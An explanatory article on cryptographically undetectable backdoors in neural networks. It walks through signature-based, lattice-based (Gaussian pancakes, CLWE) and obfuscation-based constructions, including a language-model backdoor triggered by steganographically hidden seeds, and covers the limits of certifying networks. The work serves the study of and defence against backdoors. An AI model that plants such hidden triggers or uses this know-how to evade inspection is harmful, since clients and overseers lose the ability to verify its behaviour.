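# Cryptographically undetectable backdoors and the limits of certifying trained neural networks

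## What is an undetectable backdoor?

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden property that lets anyone who holds a secret, the *backdoor key*, change the model's output on inputs of their choice. An input that activates the backdoor is called a *trigger*. On all other inputs, the model behaves as its owner expects. Security researchers have been planting backdoors in neural networks, and building detectors for them, since at least 2017. For most of that time both sides worked by trial and error, and a backdoor stayed hidden only until somebody published a better detector. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines precisely what it means for a backdoor to be undetectable by any inspector, and proves that such backdoors exist if some standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

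A neural network is a function made of layers of simple arithmetic units. Its behaviour depends on a long list of numbers called weights. Training means adjusting the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. This takes expertise and a lot of computing power, so many organisations pay somebody else to do it and receive a finished list of weights.

### The bank and the loan classifier

Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that hires an outside firm, Snoogle, to train a neural network to approve or refuse loans based on a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The bank tests the network on held-out data, which are labelled applications that were not used in training. If the network scores well, the bank can estimate roughly how often it errs on the kind of application the bank usually receives, but cannot tell whether Snoogle built it so that a tiny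 change to any application, say in the last digits of the requested amount, forces an approval. If it did, Snoogle can sell customers a "profile-cleaning" service that changes a few digits in their applications so that the network approves their loans.

The held-out test fails because it is very unlikely to contain a trigger. A test set is a random sample from the ordinary flow of applications. If triggers make up a share *p* of that flow, a test on *m* applications contains one with probability at most *mp*. For ten thousand applications and *p* = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, that is less than 10⁻²⁶, and any realistic larger test set would still almost certainly contain no triggers.

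Triggers can be very rare even though every application has one close by, because a sparse set can still lie near everything. Only one whole number in a thousand ends in 417, yet every positive number is within 500 of one that does. If ten separate fields must each meet a condition like that, and the last digits are evenly spread, the share drops to one in 10³⁰, while each field still needs only a small adjustment. The bank is worried about the worst input near each ordinary one, but it can learn almost nothing about that from accuracy, which is an average over ordinary inputs.

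### The definition

The formal definition compares two ways of producing a model. The honest procedure, *Train*, draws labelled examples from a data distribution *D* and returns a classifier *h* that outputs 1 or −1. A clean model is one produced by *Train*.

The backdoor itself is a pair of algorithms, *Backdoor* and *Activate*. Backdoor is a training procedure too, with access to the same data, but it returns two things, a classifier *g* and a backdoor key. Activate takes an input *x* and the key and returns an altered input *x′* such that

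‖*x* − *x′*‖ ≤ γ and *g*(*x′*) = −*g*(*x*).

Activate changes an input *x* into an input *x′* that is within a fixed distance γ of *x* and flips the model's output. This must work for every *x* in a specified set, which may include all inputs. For models with a graded output between −1 and 1, Activate also receives a target, either 1 or −1, and the output on *x′* must be within a fixed distance of that target. The key may contain a full description of the model, which Activate can use to compute *x′*.

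Only the last requirement makes the backdoor hard to detect. For every data distribution *D*, the models that Backdoor returns must be computationally indistinguishable from the models that Train returns.

Undetectability is therefore a property of procedures. Either procedure might produce a particular list of weights, and the backdoor is undetectable if an inspector who receives one list can do no better than guess which procedure produced it. Undetectability is also relative to Train. A network that looks like the typical output of one training procedure may look unusual for another, so the first thing to check in any theorem in this area is which honest procedure it covers.

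### Advantage, and two senses of "indistinguishable"

An inspector, in this theory, is an algorithm that receives a model and outputs 1 (alarm) or 0 (no alarm). Cryptographers call it a distinguisher. They measure it by its *advantage*, the gap between how often it raises the alarm on backdoored models and how often on clean ones:

advantage = | Pr[A(*g*) = 1] − Pr[A(*h*) = 1] |.

An inspector that always raises the alarm catches every backdoor and has an advantage of zero.

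Suppose the weights can form only three patterns, P, Q and R. Train produces them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and Backdoor with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. An inspector that raises the alarm whenever it sees R does so on 30% of backdoored models and 20% of clean ones, so its advantage is 0.1. If a coin toss decides which procedure supplies the model, this inspector identifies the right procedure 55% of the time. No test can do better, however long it runs, because the largest possible advantage equals the *total variation distance* between the two procedures, which is also 0.1. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities, here (0.1 + 0 + 0.1)/2. For continuous weights, an integral replaces the sum.

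A real network has far too many possible lists of weights for anyone to tabulate the two sets of probabilities, so a second, weaker notion is useful. Two procedures are *computationally indistinguishable* if no efficient algorithm has more than a negligible advantage in telling their outputs apart. Both "efficient" and "negligible" are defined in terms of a security parameter *n*, which one can think of as the length of the key or the dimension of the data. An *efficient algorithm* is a randomised algorithm whose running time stays below some polynomial in the size of its input. A quantity is *negligible* if, for every polynomial, it eventually stays below one over that polynomial as *n* grows. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible. It stays below 1/n¹⁰ from *n* = 59 onward, and eventually stays below 1/n¹⁰⁰ too. The quantity 1/n¹⁰ is small but not negligible. Negligibility is defined this way because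 an inspector who may repeat a test on a polynomial number of fresh models can turn a slight advantage into a large one, but a negligible advantage stays negligible.

Two distributions can be almost perfectly distinguishable given unlimited time, yet indistinguishable to any efficient test. For example, a pseudorandom generator is an efficient procedure that stretches *n* random bits into, say, 2*n* bits that look random. Its outputs cover at most 2ⁿ of the 2²ⁿ possible strings. A test with unlimited time can check whether a string is among the possible outputs, which gives it an advantage of at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ in telling them from truly random strings. If the generator is secure, every efficient test has a negligible advantage. Similarly, when a backdoor is only computationally hidden, the weights contain the evidence of it, but extracting that evidence would take too long to be feasible.

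A small total variation distance is a different kind of guarantee, because it holds even against an observer with unlimited computing power. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) constructs a backdoor for a certain class of deep networks for which this distance tends to zero as the input dimension grows relative to the width of the first layer. The distance becomes small, but it shrinks too slowly to be negligible in the cryptographic sense.

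### What the inspector may look at

A backdoor is *black-box undetectable* if it is hidden from efficient inspectors who can only choose inputs and read the model's outputs. It is *white-box undetectable* if it is hidden from efficient inspectors who see the model's full description, including every weight and connection. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a much weaker level, at which the inspector sees only averages over the data distribution, such as the error rate. "Black-box" and "white-box" describe the inspector's access here, though elsewhere in the security literature they usually describe the attacker's.

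Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* illustrates the two levels of undetectability with two kinds of customer. A company with no machine-learning staff gives a contractor its data, lets the contractor design the network, and judges the result by running it. Black-box undetectability is enough to fool that company. Another company knows exactly which network and training procedure it wants, buys only the computing power, and inspects the weights on delivery. To fool its experts, the contractor needs white-box undetectability, which is much harder to prove because the proof has to cover the network's inner workings as well as its behaviour. In the 2022 white-box constructions, the inspector is also allowed to see the training data.

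The bank's accuracy test is a rather weak black-box inspector. It efficiently draws applications, runs the model and counts errors. If backdoored models were noticeably less accurate than clean ones, the test would distinguish them and the backdoor would not be undetectable. The definition therefore implies that when clean models are highly accurate, triggers that produce wrong answers can make up only a vanishing share of the ordinary data.

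### Detecting, finding, reconstructing, removing

Detection means deciding whether a network has a backdoor. A defender may instead want to find a trigger, learn the rule that generates triggers, or obtain a network in which the backdoor no longer works. Results about detection do not necessarily apply to these other goals.

A backdoor can be easy to detect even when its triggers are hard to find. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to backdoor any classifier by adding a step that verifies a digital signature. Someone who inspects the network may well notice the added step, but no efficient algorithm without the secret signing key can find an input on which the backdoored model and the original disagree.

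If a backdoor is white-box undetectable, any efficient search for two nearby inputs with opposite outputs succeeds just as often on clean models as on backdoored ones, up to a negligible difference. Otherwise the search would be a detector, since anyone can confirm such a pair by running the model twice. Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that the output is wrong or unexpected. When Train returns clean models that have none, nobody without the key can find any in the backdoored model, even if every input has one. If clean models have many adversarial examples, as ordinary image classifiers tend to, someone without the key may be able to flip the backdoored model's output even though the backdoor is undetectable.

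Bogdanov and colleagues criticize the 2022 work on this point, because its definition does not measure how much the key adds. They report that in one of the 2022 white-box constructions, an efficient attacker without the key can outdo the person who has it. Their own definition measures the key's advantage, but for a different kind of trigger. The key yields two distinct inputs with almost the same output, instead of two nearby inputs with different outputs. For every input, the key holder must be able to find a different input whose output is within a distance δ₀ of the first input's output. An efficient algorithm that sees all the weights but lacks the key must have only a negligible probability of finding any two distinct inputs whose outputs are within a distance δ₁. The ratio δ₁/δ₀ is the strength of the backdoor, and they count a backdoor as meaningful only if the ratio exceeds 1. The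 2022 undetectability theorems still hold, but proving that a backdoor is undetectable does not prove that it gives the trainer a power other people lack.

Separately, Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor *non-replicable* if seeing triggers does not help anyone make new ones. More exactly, an attacker who can request triggers for inputs of her choice must have at most a negligibly better chance of producing a new adversarial example than one who sees only the model. The signature-based backdoor meets this definition, but their white-box backdoors, which are hidden in the random numbers used for training, do not. Activate adds the same key to every input, so anyone who has one original input and its altered version can subtract one from the other to get the key.

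It may be possible to remove a backdoor without detecting it. In Quanta Magazine, Or Zamir, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, compared this to hand sanitizer, which works whether or not you know your hands are dirty. The method he and his co-authors analyse averages the model's output over noisy copies of the input, and it protects only against triggers that change the input much less than the noise does.

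### What the proofs assume

Most of these theorems depend on a hardness assumption, a claim that no efficient algorithm solves some particular problem. The most basic is that one-way functions exist. A *one-way function* can be computed efficiently, but given its output on a random input, no efficient algorithm can find any input that produces that output, except with negligible probability. Multiplying two large primes is a familiar candidate. Practically all of modern cryptography needs one-way functions, but nobody has proved that they exist, and a proof would also prove that P does not equal NP.

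The proof uses the hardness assumption in a *reduction*. It shows how to turn any efficient inspector that detects the backdoor with more than negligible advantage into an efficient algorithm for the supposedly hard problem. If the problem is hard, no such inspector exists. This rules out even inspectors that nobody has invented yet, whereas testing a backdoor against the ten best available detectors can show only that those ten fail to detect it.

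The signature-based, black-box construction of Goldwasser and colleagues requires only that one-way functions exist. One of their white-box constructions relies on the hardness of lattice problems, a more specific assumption. A lattice is the regular grid of points formed by adding whole-number multiples of a few given vectors. Its shortest nonzero vector is easy to find in two dimensions, but in many hundreds of dimensions no known efficient algorithm finds a vector even close to that short. One version of the problem is to decide whether the shortest vector is shorter than a given length *l* or at least α times as long as *l*, where α is polynomial in the dimension and one of the two is promised to hold. Another is to find a full set of independent vectors that are all within such a factor of the shortest possible. The assumption is that at least one of these problems is hard even for quantum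 computers.

That is a stronger assumption than the existence of one-way functions, since an efficient algorithm for lattice problems could disprove it without breaking the rest of cryptography. It is still fairly safe. Cryptographers have studied lattice problems closely while standardising encryption that quantum computers cannot break, as Bogdanov and colleagues point out, and a successful attack would do damage far outside machine learning. The assumption also requires lattice problems to be hard only in the worst case, because known reductions carry that hardness over to the random instances on which the backdoors depend.

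"No efficient algorithm" is a claim about what happens as *n* increases. By itself, it doesn't establish how many hours it would take to detect a backdoor in a network of a given size. To estimate that, somebody has to fix *n* and work out how long the best known attack would take, as cryptographers do when they choose key lengths.

### Two kinds of certificate

A user who cannot rule out a backdoor by inspection might ask instead for a *proof-based certificate*, a checkable formal proof that the network has some desirable property. In the competition described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a tool receives a network, a time limit and a property, which consists of a condition on the inputs and a condition on the outputs. The tool has to prove the property or produce a counterexample. A typical property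 is that every image within a distance ε of a given image gets the same label. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the two standard criteria for judging a certifier. A certifier is *sound* if every property it certifies is true, and *complete* if it certifies every property that is true. Each is trivial to achieve alone, since a certifier that always answers "unknown" is sound and one that always answers "true" is complete. The competition's scoring reflects the field's greater concern for soundness. A correct answer earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150.

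Even a sound proof usually concerns an idealised network that computes with exact real numbers, whereas deployed networks round their results. This can make a result depend on the order of operations. In double-precision arithmetic with rounding downwards, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Szász and colleagues exploited such differences to build networks that are safe in theory but misbehave in a particular computing environment, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

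An *estimate-based certificate* is a less demanding alternative, a best guess at some quantity that describes the network's behaviour, derived from the network's structure and open to revision. The idea comes from *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022), written at the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research group. A proof checker gives no verdict until it receives a valid proof. The paper's "heuristic estimator" always returns a number, based on whatever arguments people have supplied so far, and treats two quantities as independent until someone points out a connection. The paper's example is the number of twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. A number near *N* is prime with probability of about 1/ln *N*, so the default estimate for the number of pairs up to *N* is *N*/(ln *N*)². Accounting for known connections between whether each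 number in a pair is prime raises that estimate by about 30%. The default estimate for primes that differ by 1 is the same, but it drops to nearly zero once someone points out that one of any two consecutive numbers is even.

These estimates are attractive for neural networks because they could cover failures too rare for sampling to find. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, argues that methods that examine a model's internals are more promising for such failures than methods that only run the model. But the estimates have no direct counterpart to soundness. An estimate can be reasonable given every argument found so far and still be far off, because no one has found the one connection that matters.

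## How can a backdoor be hidden in any network?

The most general construction of Goldwasser and colleagues adds a backdoor to a trained classifier without retraining it and without access to its training data. It relies on digital signatures, a standard tool for proving who wrote a message. The signer generates two matching keys, then keeps the signing key secret and publishes the verification key. She can use the signing key to compute a signature, which is a short string of bits, for any message. Anyone with the verification key can check whether a string is a valid signature of a given message.

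An attacker on a signature scheme knows the verification key and may ask the signer to sign as many messages as she has time for, choosing each one after seeing the earlier signatures. She succeeds if she then produces any valid pair of message and signature that she did not get from the signer, even if it is just a new signature for a message already signed. A scheme is *strongly unforgeable* if every efficient attacker succeeds with only negligible probability. Moni Naor, Moti Yung and John Rompel showed around 1990 that such schemes exist if one-way functions do.

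Valid pairs are therefore easy to recognise but practically impossible to find without the signing key. A good set of triggers needs the same two properties.

### From a checksum to a signature

Goldwasser and colleagues start with a simpler backdoor that uses no cryptography. The attacker chooses a secret pattern of *n* random bits and divides the input's coordinates into *n* groups. Each group gives one bit, which records whether its number of non-negative coordinates is odd or even. An input is a trigger if these *n* bits match the secret pattern. Any particular input matches with probability 2⁻ⁿ, but flipping the signs of at most *n* coordinates turns any input into a match.

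This backdoor has two weaknesses. The network's weights contain the pattern, so someone who reads them can find it. All triggers also share this pattern, so someone who collects enough of them can work it out and make new triggers.

Signatures replace the fixed pattern with one that depends on the input. Suppose that inputs are strings of bits, and divide each into a long message *w*, a single bit *y*, and a string σ as long as a signature. If *h* is the original classifier, the backdoored classifier *g* is

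*g*(*w*, *y*, σ) = (−1)ʸ if σ is a valid signature of (*w*, *y*), and *h*(*w*, *y*, σ) otherwise.

The verification key is part of *g*, and the signing key is the backdoor key. The signing key's holder makes a trigger by setting *y* to encode the output she wants (0 for an output of 1, and 1 for an output of −1), signing (*w*, *y*), and replacing σ with the signature. If signatures have *n* bits, this changes at most *n* + 1 bits of the input, or about 0.1% of a million-bit input for a thousand-bit signature. The construction also works for real-valued inputs.

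Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if one-way functions exist, every training procedure has a backdoor of this kind that is both black-box undetectable and non-replicable. The backdoored classifier can still be a neural network. Verifying a signature is a computation on bits, so a Boolean circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can do it, and any such circuit has an equivalent neural network of the same depth. Some signature schemes can be verified with a fixed number of layers. These layers run alongside the original ones, so the backdoor adds no depth to a network that already has at least that many.

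### Why a difference between the models is a forgery

The proof is a reduction of the kind described above. Suppose an efficient inspector that can only query the model tells *g* from *h* with an advantage of 1%. The two classifiers give the same answer to every query that does not contain a valid signature, so the inspector can distinguish them only by submitting a query that does. It must therefore submit such a query in at least 1% of its runs.

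A forger could use the inspector to forge a signature. Given somebody else's verification key, she trains a classifier *h*, adds the verification step to get *g*, and runs the inspector on *g*. Before answering each query, she checks it for a valid signature, which requires only the verification key. When she finds one, she stops and presents it as her forgery. She succeeds at least 1% of the time without requesting any signatures. This is impossible if the scheme is unforgeable, so no such inspector exists. The same argument rules out any non-negligible advantage.

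The argument holds even if the forger gives the inspector the full description of *g*, which contains the verification key but no further information about the signing key. An inspector who reads every weight, finds the verification step, removes it to recover *h* and compares the two classifiers still cannot find an input on which they disagree.

### Why seeing triggers does not help

Every customer who buys a cleaned profile from Snoogle learns one trigger. If Snoogle had used the checksum, customers could pool their profiles, recover the pattern and set up a rival service. Because Snoogle uses signatures instead, each customer gets one that is valid only for her own application.

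Non-replicability, as defined earlier, compares an attacker who can request triggers with one who sees only the model. Each tries to produce two nearby inputs with different outputs, and the first may not reuse a trigger she received. Requiring that nobody can find any new adversarial example would be simpler but too demanding, because the original classifier may have its own adversarial examples.

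To prove that the signature-based backdoor meets the definition, Goldwasser and colleagues show how the second attacker can succeed without seeing any of Snoogle's triggers. She generates a new key pair, replaces Snoogle's verification key in the model with her own, and runs the first attacker's algorithm on the altered model. Whenever the algorithm requests a trigger, she makes one with her new signing key. The algorithm eventually outputs two nearby inputs on which the model gives different outputs. Except with negligible probability, neither input contains a new valid signature, since that would be a forgery. The altered model and Snoogle's model therefore both give the same output as the original classifier *h* on each input, so the pair is an ordinary adversarial example of *h*.

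The proof needs *strong* unforgeability. Under the more common, weaker requirement, an attacker might be able to turn one signature into a second valid signature of the same message, which would give her a new trigger.

If the original classifier has no adversarial examples, even someone who has seen many triggers for the backdoored one cannot find another.

### What a reader of the weights may notice

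The theorem does not rule out detection by inspectors who see the weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the verification step. An owner who recognises this step can delete it, or keep the verification key and use it to detect triggers as they arrive. If the owner never looks, the backdoor may remain permanently, since most natural versions of it survive further training by gradient descent.

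An appendix to the 2022 paper describes a version based on lattice problems, in which verification takes only four layers. Goldwasser and colleagues think the resulting network looks more like an ordinarily trained one, but they could not use this resemblance to prove that the backdoor is undetectable. Work from 2024 builds cryptographic circuits into transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Here too, no one without the key can find a trigger, even with access to the weights, but according to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), the method does not achieve full white-box undetectability.

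### Indistinguishability obfuscation

One remedy is to scramble the network so thoroughly that nobody can recognise the verification step. Cryptographers call this obfuscation. Ideally, reading an obfuscated program would reveal only what one could learn by running it. Boaz Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no method can do this for all programs, and proposed a weaker goal that might be achievable.

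*Indistinguishability obfuscation* uses an efficient randomised algorithm to rewrite a Boolean circuit as another circuit with the same output on every input. Its security guarantee is that if two circuits have the same size and give the same output on every input, their obfuscated forms are computationally indistinguishable.

For example, the circuits "*a* AND (*b* OR *c*)" and "(*a* AND *b*) OR (*a* AND *c*)" agree on all eight possible inputs. The first has two gates and the second has three, so one first makes them the same size by giving the shorter circuit an extra gate that doesn't affect its output. After obfuscation, no efficient algorithm can determine which of the two circuits was obfuscated. With unlimited time, one could achieve this by listing all circuits of the given size in a fixed order and replacing each circuit with the first on the list that computes the same function.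 Both examples would then become the same circuit. It is much harder to get a similar effect efficiently for large circuits, but Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how in 2021, under assumptions that cryptographers regard as well founded.

Goldwasser and colleagues considered this remedy and wrote that its guarantees "are not strong enough to yield white-box undetectability". They did not elaborate, but the remedy has two clear gaps. First, the guarantee applies only to circuits that agree on every input, and the backdoored classifier disagrees with the original on triggers. Second, if the honest training procedure returns ordinary networks, an obfuscated network stands out whether or not it contains a backdoor.

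### A lock that may have no key

Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) found a way around both gaps in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*. For the first, they add another check, based on a pseudorandom generator that turns a seed of *n* bits into 2*n* bits. The backdoored circuit stores a string *t* of 2*n* bits. An input is a trigger only if one designated part is a seed that the generator turns into *t*, and another part is a valid signature of the rest. A dishonest trainer picks a random seed, computes *t* from it, and keeps the seed as part of the backdoor key.

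Now suppose that *t* is a truly random string instead. The generator can produce only a tiny share of all strings of that length, so almost certainly no seed produces *t*. In that case, no input passes the check, and the circuit gives the same output as the clean one on every input. A signature check cannot replace this check, because every message has a valid signature, so some inputs always pass.

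The proof compares the clean circuit with the backdoored one by way of this third circuit, whose lock has no key:

- The clean circuit and the circuit with the keyless lock agree on every input, so their obfuscated forms are computationally indistinguishable.
- The circuit with the keyless lock and the backdoored circuit differ only in whether *t* is random or comes from the generator. Anyone who receives a string *t* can build the circuit around it and obfuscate the result. An efficient inspector who could tell the two obfuscated circuits apart would therefore also be able to tell the generator's output from random bits, which contradicts the generator's security.

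An inspector has only a negligible advantage in telling the clean circuit from the backdoored one, because that advantage is at most the sum of three negligible terms: the inspector's advantage in each of these two comparisons and the probability that the random string happens to have a seed.

The trainer needs puzzles that are hard when drawn at random, and a secure pseudorandom generator supplies them. Kalavasis and colleagues discuss an alternative in which the lock is a logical formula, and the key is a choice of true or false for each variable that makes the formula true. Deciding whether such a key exists is presumed to be hard, but this means only that no efficient algorithm gives the right answer for *all* formulas, which is not enough here. If the trainer always used one particular formula, a fast algorithm with the key already written into it would detect the backdoor.

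The generator is enough to make the backdoor undetectable, but every trigger contains the same seed, so anyone who saw one trigger could make others. The signature prevents this because it has to match the rest of the input. Kalavasis and colleagues say this part of the construction needs obfuscation, since someone reading the network could otherwise see the secret signing key. That does not fit their own formula, which, like the one from 2022, contains only the public verification key.

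### The theorem for classifiers

Kalavasis and colleagues address the second gap by redefining honest training. In their "honest obfuscated pipeline", a firm trains a network by any method it likes, converts it into a Boolean circuit, obfuscates the circuit, and converts the result back into a neural network. A dishonest firm follows the same steps but inserts the lock just before obfuscation. The final conversion cannot reveal the backdoor, because it is a public procedure that an inspector could run on either obfuscated circuit.

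Their theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, and that an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator exists for circuits of polynomial size. It covers trained networks whose inputs and output lie between 0 and 1 and which are *L*-Lipschitz, meaning that the output never changes by more than *L* times the largest change in any input coordinate. For every such network, every target output *c* and every ε > 0, there is a backdoor with these properties:

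- The backdoored network is computationally indistinguishable from the honestly obfuscated one, even for inspectors who see all the weights.
- The backdoor is non-replicable.
- No coordinate of a trigger differs from the original input by more than ε, and the output on a trigger is within ε of *c*.

The changes can be this small because the seed and the signature occupy only the last binary digits of each coordinate. The Lipschitz condition limits the error from rounding the inputs when the network is converted to a circuit. If the circuit keeps *k* binary digits of each coordinate, the output error is at most *L*/2ᵏ. For *L* = 100 and *k* = 20, that is about 0.0001.

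The published description leaves out the condition that the honest firm must pad its circuits to the same size as the backdoored ones. Indistinguishability obfuscation hides differences only between circuits of equal size, and the lock adds gates, so without padding an inspector might be able to detect the backdoor by counting gates. Padding is routine in cryptography, so the omission is easy to repair, but the honest firm must then leave room in every model for a backdoor it does not install.

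### Language models

A prompt is a sequence of words or word fragments, so it has no last digits in which to hide a seed. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore assume that a *steganographic function* exists, meaning a way to hide a string of bits in a prompt and read it out again. They suggest that typos could carry the bits, with a correct spelling for 0 and a misspelling for 1, but they leave the design of such a function to others.

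The backdoored model contains two complete language models, an honest one and a malicious one. The malicious one answers if the string hidden in the prompt is the right seed. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that this combined model behaves exactly like the malicious model on triggers, and that it is white-box undetectable when the honest procedure also obfuscates its models. Both results rely on the same assumptions as before, plus the existence of a steganographic function.

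This theorem is weaker than the one for classifiers. It doesn't include non-replicability, because the construction drops the signature check and anyone who can decode one trigger has the seed. Kalavasis and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to define the property for text. Their formal definition of a steganographic function requires only that the hidden string can be recovered, not that the altered prompt keeps its meaning or looks natural. The theorem therefore guarantees that the model looks clean, but its triggers may look suspicious. The backdoored circuit also contains an entire second language model, so the honest firm would need to pad its own circuit by about that much.

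### Objections

Bogdanov and colleagues object that the honest models in this construction are contrived, because they too must contain obfuscated circuits. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues made much the same objection to earlier work by Ankur Moitra, Elchanan Mossel and Colin Sandon, who had used obfuscation to build a model that fits its training data and mislabels everything else, yet is indistinguishable from a model that generalises well. Goldwasser and colleagues argued that such a model does not look like anything natural training algorithms produce, and so is not undetectable in their sense.

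Kalavasis and colleagues defend their starting point by arguing that firms have good reasons to obfuscate their networks. A network's weights can reveal trade secrets and private training data, and software companies already protect their programs by shipping them in compiled form, without the source code. The motive is plausible, but compiling a program takes very little computation, while indistinguishability obfuscation takes an enormous amount. Bogdanov and colleagues describe the known constructions as far from practical, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) makes the same assessment. Kalavasis and colleagues call their own constructions "purely theoretical". They leave open whether more efficient obfuscation methods without a proof of security would work in practice, and whether a weaker cryptographic tool could replace indistinguishability obfuscation in the proof.

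The bank can also protect itself by ordering a network trained in the ordinary way and rejecting an obfuscated one. Kalavasis and colleagues do not claim to cover that case, and they think it unlikely that backdoors that are both white-box undetectable and non-replicable exist for arbitrary training procedures.

If the theorem's assumptions hold, no efficient algorithm can reliably decide from an arbitrary network's weights whether the network contains a backdoor, because every such algorithm fails on obfuscated networks. The theorem does not rule out a detector meant only for networks that come straight from ordinary training.

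## How can a backdoor hide in the random numbers used for training?

For one simple kind of network, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that if lattice problems are hard, a trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can detect, even when honest training involves no obfuscation. The trainer runs a well-known algorithm on the client's data and cheats only when drawing the algorithm's random numbers.

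### Random Fourier features

Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht published the algorithm in 2007 under the name *random Fourier features*. It produces a network with a single hidden layer of *m* units. Each unit *i* has a vector of weights *gᵢ*, with one weight per input coordinate, and a phase *bᵢ*. The trainer draws all these weights independently from the standard normal distribution and the phases uniformly from the numbers between 0 and 1, and never adjusts either. On an input *x*, the unit outputs the feature

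cos(2π(⟨*gᵢ*, *x*⟩ + *bᵢ*)),

where ⟨*gᵢ*, *x*⟩ is the inner product, the sum of each weight times the matching coordinate of *x*. The expression ⟨*gᵢ*, *x*⟩ + *bᵢ* is an angle measured in full turns. Adding a whole turn leaves the cosine unchanged, and adding half a turn reverses its sign.

Training sets only the output weights *w*₁, …, *wₘ*. The finished classifier is

*h*(*x*) = sgn( Σᵢ *wᵢ* cos(2π(⟨*gᵢ*, *x*⟩ + *bᵢ*)) ),

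where sgn gives 1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones. Because the hidden layer stays fixed, the trainer only has to fit a linear classifier to the features, which is far easier than training every layer.

The method works because the random cosine features of two inputs reflect how far apart the inputs are. If the distance is *r*, the correlation between their features, averaged over the random draw, is exp(−2π²*r*²), which is close to 1 for neighbouring inputs and close to 0 for distant ones. Kernel methods, an older family of classifiers, compute this kind of similarity directly for pairs of examples. Rahimi and Recht showed that enough random features work nearly as well. For a fixed accuracy, the number needed grows only slightly faster than the number of input coordinates.

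### A shift that reverses every feature

Suppose there is a vector *s* whose inner product with every *gᵢ* is a whole number plus one half. Adding *s* to any input then shifts every unit's angle by a whole number of turns plus half a turn. Every cosine changes sign, so the weighted sum does too, and the classifier gives the opposite answer.

For example, in a network with two input coordinates and three units, let *s* = (1, 2) and let the input be *x* = (1, 0). Then *x* + *s* = (2, 2).

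| Unit | Weights *g* | Phase *b* | ⟨*g*, *s*⟩ | Angle at *x* | Cosine at *x* | Angle at *x* + *s* | Cosine at *x* + *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.3, 0.6) | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.809 | 2.6 | −0.809 |
| 2 | (−0.9, 0.2) | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.8 | 0.309 | −1.3 | −0.309 |
| 3 | (0.7, −0.1) | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.4 | −0.809 | 1.9 | 0.809 |

If training produces the output weights 2, 1 and −1, the weighted sum at *x* is 1.618 + 0.309 + 0.809 = 2.736, and the classifier outputs 1. At *x* + *s* the sum is −2.736, and the classifier outputs −1. With other output weights the sum would be different, but adding *s* would still reverse its sign. A trainer who has fixed *s* in advance can therefore train the output layer honestly, on any data and by any method, without affecting the backdoor.

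Honestly drawn weights generally don't line up this way. If *s* is reasonably long, the fractional parts of its inner products with normally distributed weights spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, so adding *s* to the input shifts the phases of different units by unrelated amounts. The dishonest trainer has to draw weights that line up but still look normally distributed.

### Gaussian pancakes

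The weight vectors *g* for which ⟨*g*, *s*⟩ is a whole number plus one half form parallel planes spaced 1/‖*s*‖ apart. The trainer draws each *gᵢ* very close to one of these planes. Along *s*, the weights fill only thin slices of the bell curve, but in every perpendicular direction they follow the ordinary bell curve. Cryptographers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes".

Joan Bruna, Oded Regev and colleagues studied such distributions in *Continuous LWE* (2020). LWE stands for *Learning With Errors*, a problem on which many lattice-based encryption schemes depend. An LWE instance is a list of linear equations in secret whole numbers. The arithmetic wraps around at some number *q*, and each right-hand side is off by a small random error. Anyone could solve the equations by elimination if they were exact, but nobody knows an efficient method that works with the errors.

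*Continuous Learning With Errors*, or CLWE, replaces the whole numbers with real ones. Each sample is a pair (*y*, *z*), in which *y* is a vector of *d* independent standard normal numbers and

*z* = γ⟨*y*, *u*⟩ + *e* (mod 1).

Here *u* is a secret vector of length 1, *e* is normal noise with standard deviation β, and "mod 1" means keeping only the fractional part. The number γ sets how quickly *z* cycles as *y* moves in the secret direction. The problem is to tell such pairs from pairs in which *z* is uniformly random and unrelated to *y*.

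If we keep only the vectors *y* whose *z* is close to a chosen value, they form pancakes. The original work chose 0, which puts γ⟨*y*, *u*⟩ near whole numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues need half turns, where γ⟨*y*, *u*⟩ is near the midpoint between whole numbers, so they choose 1/2 and note that the original hardness proof adapts easily. The backdoor key is *s* = γ*u*.

### Why the direction is hard to find

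*Continuous LWE* proves that any efficient algorithm for CLWE would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating worst-case lattice problems to within polynomial factors. In the version the backdoor uses, γ must be at least 2√*d* and at most polynomial in the dimension, and β can shrink no faster than one over a polynomial. The resulting lattice algorithm is quantum even if the CLWE algorithm runs on an ordinary computer, so the backdoor theorem must assume that lattice problems are hard for quantum computers too.

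*Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* (2022) later gave a direct reduction from LWE to CLWE that needs no quantum step. Combined with an earlier result about LWE, this reduction shows that CLWE is hard if certain worst-case lattice problems are hard for ordinary computers.

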